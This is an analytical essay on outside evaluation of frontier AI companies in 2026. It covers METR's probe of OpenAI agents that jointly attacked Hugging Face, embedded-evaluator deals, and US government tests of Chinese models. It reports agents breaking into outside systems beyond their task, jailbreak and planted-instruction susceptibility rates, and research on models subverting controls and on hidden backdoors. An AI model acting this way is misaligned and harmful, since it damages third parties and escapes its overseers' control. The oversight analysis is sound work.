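In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of hacking tasks when hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 28 METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted the investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. A day later OpenAI agreed to an investigation on narrower terms.

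METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out those terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, would answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

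The agreement excluded from the investigation how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI was investigating. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for data and question staff, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

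The investigation on OpenAI's premises was planned to take two days but took six, over three visits, because the investigators kept finding that their data was incomplete. Their main evidence was a copy of the messages the agents had sent each other and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators reported afterwards |
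|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, later about 285 | They could not draw confident conclusions, partly because the full set of messages arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | They had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |

The investigators could measure the gap by comparing the agents' messages with their transcripts. After the second visit they took 100 messages at random, found 15 that concerned the attack, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found three, and OpenAI found six after a more thorough search. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited them back to analyse a fuller set, which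 they received 17 days after their first visit began and 11 days before they published.

This does not show that OpenAI was stalling. After the first visit, the investigators asked for more data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI, whose own investigation was still under way, accepted the offer and said that a complete set would take much more time to assemble. Still, OpenAI had chosen the transcripts for the first two visits, and a report based on them alone would have used only a small part of the evidence.

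### What OpenAI removed and changed

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It removed some figures about the transcripts and parts of some agents' names, which it treated as intellectual property. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they noted.

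OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The public cannot compare the drafts, so it cannot tell how much the emphasis changed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators' final report was 91 pages long and came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

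In a footnote, METR also admits that the investigators knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and the report contains a lot of embarrassing detail, including an estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack. But even a careful reader cannot assess what the investigators left out or toned down, though Cotra has since argued that such a reader can judge what the report means about as well as its authors can.

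The admission complicates the idea that reputation keeps an inspector honest. In Kydd's repeated model, the misled party can dismiss the mediator, but in METR's case, the company under inspection decides whether to invite it back. METR therefore has a strong reason to keep companies' secrets, and also a reason to be gentle with them in public. Its reputation with readers gives it a reason to be more candid, but it depends on the companies for access to their models.

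### Why the companies consented

METR refuses payment for all of this work, so that policy cannot explain why a company accepted one exercise and not another. Like other independence rules, it does more to reassure the public than to reassure the company.

The four companies joined the Frontier Risk Report months before the attack on Hugging Face, so they did not need pressure from an incident to take part. Such pressure may well explain why OpenAI let outsiders into an unfinished investigation, and why it agreed so soon after METR's proposal. But OpenAI also had other reasons to agree, since it had already worked with METR for more than three years and it used METR's findings in its own report.

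A narrow scope was not essential either, since the Frontier Risk Report covered a wide range of each company's internal work. It may have mattered more at OpenAI, where the questions stayed the same as the amount of data grew. Investigating OpenAI's safeguards or training methods could have exposed more of its secrets and perhaps more of its mistakes, though nobody outside the negotiations knows whether OpenAI would have refused such an investigation.

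Control over disclosure has the best support. In both exercises the companies could stop METR from publishing their non-public information, and Anthropic had at least that much control over the two reviews of its August 2026 risk report. Reuters has seen a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and its sources say Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed Reuters' broader account of how much control it had sought. The companies accepted the Frontier Risk Report without a veto over the whole text, so they did not need that much control. But no company has given METR this kind of access without keeping some control over what METR published, so the evidence cannot show whether any company would.

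Companies may also have agreed because they already knew METR, which had handled unreleased models for years before it asked for more. They might have turned away a newcomer offering the same terms. These cases cannot separate familiarity from the other explanations without evidence of which companies refused, and which terms they refused.

At least two of the four companies kept cooperating with METR. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents, conducted by one METR employee and one Redwood employee. The same month, six weeks after METR disclosed the attacks on its own systems, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR lists no new published work with Google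 or Meta up to early November, though the list would not include private or unfinished work.

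## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months at a time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in a September 12 essay calling for the industry to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's central promise, that each frontier AI company would give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did.

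Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day. According to Reuters, Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

In late September President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not explain how to carry it out. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Each company therefore still had to negotiate terms with each evaluator and could refuse.

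The negotiations were harder than the companies' pledges implied. Reuters' sources say that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic had softened its position by October 8. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Familiarity affected the terms at Anthropic, which said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones until they had established a working relationship.

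### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the evidence about its models would help malicious actors or competitors if made public. It therefore wants outside evaluators to examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

Reuters reports that Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, and in October METR was the only evaluator in it.

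METR's six embedded employees have Anthropic laptops and office space. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

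SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the current review is finished.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Accenture could see or how it would report. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and trying to make them misbehave. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic wants evaluators who do not depend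 on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. That reason also makes Accenture less likely to leak, so it could suit Anthropic well even if the public distrusts it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company set out separate terms for each:

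- **Apollo Research** tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will ask whether training encourages models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
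- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
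- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. It will publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and its intended readership supports that view. The other three are closer to inspectors. The table compares the terms of two of them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
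|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk staff | Agreed models and periods, with relevant code, data and training results | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
| **Limits** | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more |
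| **Publication** | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories | OpenAI can seek redaction of confidential information | OpenAI can seek redaction of non-public information, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

Like METR, Transluce accepts no payment from the company it evaluates. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and lends it equipment and workspace.

OpenAI's terms do not give evaluators employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at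 all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are public. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but welcomes the credible evaluators and useful investigations, which OpenAI agreed to voluntarily.

OpenAI explains the narrow terms by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce already plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If they do, the narrow terms will look like a trial period, similar to the one Anthropic is giving SecureBio.

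Some details of Transluce's agreement resemble arms control practice. OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, much as a state can reject a named inspector. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI granted or refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can count a refusal against OpenAI. Readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report could not do the same with a withdrawal, because companies were free to leave without public notice.

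Transluce will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so redaction will not keep the evidence from everyone who might act on it, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to offset. Transluce will study at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models already on sale, which outsiders can already test to some extent.

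### What employees can tell evaluators

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could check the monitoring records and report any gap it found. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. Requiring such evidence protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories, and it gives OpenAI a reason to answer, because readers will learn of a refusal. But Apollo can't ask without revealing what it has heard, and OpenAI might then guess who said it.

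OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally.

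METR had asked in October for private interviews with staff. A company that sits in on interviews, or approves who is interviewed, can make sure nobody reveals an unrelated secret, but its involvement also makes it harder for an employee to contradict the company.

Employees may be even more careful if they fear for their jobs. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings expose the dangers of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out and so writes from the employees' side. The firings alone do not prove retaliation, because an employer can also dismiss people for reasons unrelated to safety, such as misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. But they could still discourage remaining employees from telling an evaluator anything their managers have not approved.

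### Keeping secrets from rivals

The companies fear that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. One of Reuters' sources described two safeguards under discussion. Company employees would watch the evaluators as they work, and no evaluator could work at two companies at once.

An observer might catch someone copying a file but could not stop an evaluator from remembering a training method. The observer would also see the evaluators' tests, which Brundage and colleagues want to keep hidden from the company. Few employees would speak freely about a safety failure in front of a colleague assigned to watch.

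The bar on working at two companies at once does less damage to an evaluation, provided that it applies to individuals. A bar on whole organisations would prevent METR from working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both agreed to work with it. A bar on individuals requires more people, however. Separate six-person teams at all six companies that signed the White House accord would need 36 people, and Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35. The bar also stops applying when an evaluator's job ends, unless the evaluator has to wait before starting at a rival. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods", which could require such a wait.

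Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic bars even METR researchers who work with it on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. This is in addition to the codenames and restricted files that METR already uses. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may work for other companies too, though it says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

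The architecture can matter a great deal, as it did in the Frontier Risk Report, where METR checked for unwritten reasoning. To repeat that check, an embedded evaluator would first have to persuade Anthropic that it was important enough.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project, drew on about eleven weeks of internal data and on staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for much of the change. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers.

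Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was studying. His safety argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot test it, because a company that cared only about its lead would have removed the same passages.

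McCandlish stressed that this project began well before the embedding programme and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the earlier project, but the embedding agreement lets it redact only narrow categories. METR's first embedded report should show whether these narrower redaction rights make more evidence public.

### The evaluators' own conditions

In September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on the minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories ask for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. They also ask companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" and have no other significant business with those companies.

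METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to meeting these conditions. SecureBio needs approval to publish, so it does not control its findings, and Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Transluce has editorial control over its report but lacks broad access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also requires that evaluators have enough resources and that their findings influence the company's decisions, neither of which publication rights alone would secure.

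A separate team or a waiting period between companies is compatible with the letter. Constant observation is much harder to reconcile with it, because an observed evaluator or employee has little protection from retaliation. For companies that mainly fear leaks, restricting people's movement between companies would therefore interfere less with the evaluation than restricting what they can say.

The people who wrote the letter also have an interest in how companies define independence. A rule against commercial ties excludes a consultancy like Accenture, but it does not cover friendships, shared donors or staff who move between evaluators and AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the Forum's members for such ties. Bak-Coleman says many of them grew out of the same network of charities, whose donors also invest in AI companies. A METR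 board member was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

Gyges makes the most detailed case against METR's independence. The most serious charge concerns social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' independence rules applied to it.

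The charge also concerns METR's funding. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the organisation that METR split off from in 2023. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme recently gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

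METR defends itself with disclosure and rules about money. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR also refuses funding from employees of the companies it evaluates. In August METR said it had raised $71 million in six months, and its donors include the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. If the RAND grant was part of that sum, it made up about a seventh. Bak-Coleman quotes METR's test for conflicts of interest, in which staff ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

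Bak-Coleman thinks the public might well answer yes. METR's rules prohibit direct payments, but an investor in Anthropic can still give to a charity that gives to METR. The rules also let METR use the companies' models for free, and Gyges values that access at millions of dollars.

These ties could make METR too lenient towards Anthropic or lead it to favour Anthropic over competitors. The public has more reason to fear leniency, while a rival company has more reason to fear favouritism. An evaluator could show either without the other. For example, it could be lenient with every company without hurting OpenAI, or pass OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic and still write harsh reports about both.

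The acceleration report is some evidence that METR is not lenient toward Anthropic. METR published it while Anthropic was preparing to go public and Amodei was calling for slower progress, so the finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was inconvenient for the company. The evidence is modest because McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and, as Gyges points out, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

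The evidence on whether METR favours one developer over another is mixed. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR has published embarrassing findings about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but Tom's Guide reports that it is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. The donors' investments, however, lean towards Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with the company.

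OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence of how a competitor of Anthropic views METR. It agreed to further assessments by METR a month after Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, two months after Gyges published these charges, and less than three months after METR's report on Hugging Face. Either OpenAI did not believe that METR served Anthropic, or it thought its own controls on access and publication were enough to offset the risk. We cannot tell which from METR's narrow terms, because Apollo and Transluce received narrow terms too.

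Google, Meta and xAI have given METR access to models, but that was before Anthropic proposed it as an embedded evaluator. By signing the White House accord, they committed to independent evaluation but not to METR in particular, so their signatures are not evidence of how neutral they consider METR now.

### Whether law can replace consent

When access is voluntary, the company can choose its evaluator and can stop cooperating. Gyges contrasts this with banking, where supervisors have legal authority and banks cannot opt out. Anthropic admits that its comparison with bank supervision is imperfect.

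The European Union has the clearest legal power to inspect AI models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies, or if the model may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026.

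The company does not choose the experts, so the Act removes one of the main reasons to suspect a lenient evaluation. Inspection still depends partly on the company's consent, because a company accepts the Act's terms by putting a model on the European market, much as a state accepts inspection by joining a treaty. It can avoid those terms by staying out of that market. The Act also focuses on marketed models, so it is poorly suited to examining systems that a company builds and uses only internally, which are a main reason for embedding evaluators. An American company might also suspect European experts of favouring European competitors, although the Act requires the officials and experts to protect trade secrets.

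California relies more on disclosure. SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It does not require audits or give auditors the right to enter. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 also protects certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, which could help evaluators if it makes staff less afraid to talk.

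The FRONTIER Act is still a federal bill, so it cannot compel access. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz was not convinced it was better than passing nothing, and the critic Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to set a very high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so a strong federal right of inspection does not seem imminent.

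American authorities can already demand information through investigations and lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry, and California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These can force a company to hand over documents, but usually after something has gone wrong, and the company will answer through its lawyers. An embedded evaluator may learn more and learn it sooner by asking an engineer an ordinary question.

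Even with strong legal power, inspectors would depend partly on the company's help. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, a law could have penalized OpenAI for deliberately withholding transcripts. But it would not have revealed whether anything was missing, and the investigators would still have needed people at OpenAI who knew where to look.

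## United States government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It mostly did this by downloading the models' published weights and testing them itself, which anyone can do without the developer's help or permission. CAISI's official duties include promoting American AI.

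### An evaluator with a national mission

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that CAISI would replace the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its duties. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and serves as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government. It also assesses "adversary AI systems" and looks for backdoors in them. It opposes burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helps to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

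A Chinese developer tested by CAISI therefore faces an evaluator that works for its competitors' government and, in some respects, for its competitors. It also coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and collaborates with the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports of advanced chips. The centre has been renamed, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same duties.

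### What the tests found

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), some public and some private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model cost 35% less on average for comparable work.

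The differences in security were much larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions that diverted them from their user's task.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers to politically sensitive questions, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. In its announcement, NIST said only that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such narratives as the American models, which sounds worse than the percentages do.

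Lutnick went further, calling the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The test could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general, because all the foreign models in it came from one company.

Later announcements were more restrained. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. It was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, however, and behind the leading American models. On one set of mathematics problems Kimi scored 93.1%, higher than any of the three American models in the comparison. It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

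In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

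In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI noted that the simulated network had no active defenders. They did not mention adversaries or American dominance in their announcement.

### Testing without consent

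CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how the centre tests a model without its developer's involvement. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than using Z.ai's online service. Z.ai could not refuse the test, watch it or make the model behave differently for the tester. The nearest equivalent in arms control is a satellite that photographs a missile base without entering the country.

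The developer also has little to fear from leaks, since it has already published what the evaluators examine. But even if the evaluators keep every secret, the developer can lose customers if the findings are bad, or lose access to a market if a government acts on them.

Testing a model without its developer's help can make the results less accurate. CAISI ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Z.ai had published that prompt, but a developer may know of other settings that it has not published. To check for mistakes in its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported results on two benchmarks.

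A test of published weights also reveals little about how the developer made the model. Outsiders rely on DeepSeek's own account of its training data. In statements quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained the base version of V3 on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A White House official has accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand and of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice called distillation. A benchmark score cannot show where the chips were, and it is weak evidence about the source of the training data.

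These tests also cannot show which unpublished models a company has or what it does with them. CAISI acknowledges that even the company's public service may behave differently from the downloaded weights. Officials also worry about hidden backdoors, though Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* says nobody has produced solid evidence of them. A test that finds no backdoor would not rule one out, because a well-made backdoor stays inactive until someone uses the right trigger.

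A developer can make testing depend on its consent again by keeping its weights private. The Kimi K3 assessment is a small example, because the institutes published it before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their cyber tests, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

### The lack of Chinese reactions

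There is almost no public record of how Chinese officials, companies or experts reacted to these tests, though officials have commented on related disputes. Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025) reports a foreign ministry spokesperson's response to the worldwide attention DeepSeek was getting, but that was seven months before CAISI published its evaluation. In September 2026 another spokesperson, Mao Ning, told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations and smears". The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* shows that Mao was responding to an American intelligence advisory about distillation, not the tests.

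The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change. The change could be a response to the July assessment, but Moonshot said more generally that it did not want to release open weights that extend the frontier of cyber capability. The week before, China had also proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware.

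A company's silence about a test is not evidence of distrust, because it might think the evaluator is biased, accept the results, or want to avoid drawing attention to them. All three companies released further open-weight models after CAISI had tested their earlier ones, so the tests did not stop them from publishing, but they had strong commercial reasons to continue whatever they thought of CAISI.

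### Objections to the methods and to the tester

The clearest disagreement over methods concerns how far Chinese models are behind. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI got its figure by treating models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

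p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then looked at how long ago American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The size of this gap depends on the tasks chosen. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning. It used a single benchmark to measure DeepSeek V4's abstract reasoning, on which the model scored 46% against 63% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The two models were almost level on graduate science questions, at 90% and 91%. A set of tasks with more science and less abstract reasoning would have made the gap look smaller.

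CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It could still have chosen a set that happened to suit American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to a different index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant, while CAISI's shows it widening. Other researchers can examine this technical objection by changing the benchmarks and weights. The Decoder also remarks that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". This objection to the tester is a reason to check the scores, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

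Some technical objections concern how to interpret the results. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters their developers include in their public services, but ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights. The comparison is useful to a business that wants to host GLM-5.2 itself. It is less fair to Z.ai's own service, because the test would have missed any filters Z.ai adds there.

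CAISI's censorship findings have a similar limit, because they may not apply to models that companies build from DeepSeek's output. Semafor describes an experiment in which CTGT, an American AI company, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The new model did not reproduce DeepSeek's censorship on a question about Uyghur detention camps.

CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. Kydd's reasoning about biased mediators implies that these findings are among the easiest to believe, because an agency that wanted only to promote American AI would have had no reason to report them.

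Even if the staff are honest, the published record can mislead if their superiors decide what to release. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, the congressman Ro Khanna asked about reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, and complained that it had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If it did stop, Chinese developers were spared some bad publicity, so political control need not always work against them, but they cannot tell what else officials have held back.

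### Whether a different tester would help

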